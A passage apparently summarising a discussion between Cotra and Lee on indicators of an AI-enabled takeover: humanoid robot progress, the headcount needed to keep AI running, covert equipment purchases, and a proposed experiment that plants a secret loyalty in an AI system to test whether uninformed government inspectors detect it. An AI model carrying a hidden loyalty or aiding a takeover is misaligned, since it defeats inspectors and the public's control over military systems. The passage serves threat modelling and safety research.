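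To track progress toward automated factories, Cotra and Lee would both look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs, and Cotra would want a graph of how fast robotic hands improve. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years, Cotra would expect automated factories to take longer. Lee would expect them sooner if large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids appeared, even if their hands worked poorly.

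Cotra also wants someone to count how many people it takes to keep today's AI running, from miners to chip technicians. She guesses tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced workers might be enough, and command of a nation's labor would matter much less.

The argument about money would weaken if a private buyer got specialized equipment from a fully booked manufacturer within weeks, without the government learning what it was for. To study the danger of a takeover, researchers could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system and test whether government inspectors who hadn't been told what the loyalty was could find it before approving the system for military use.
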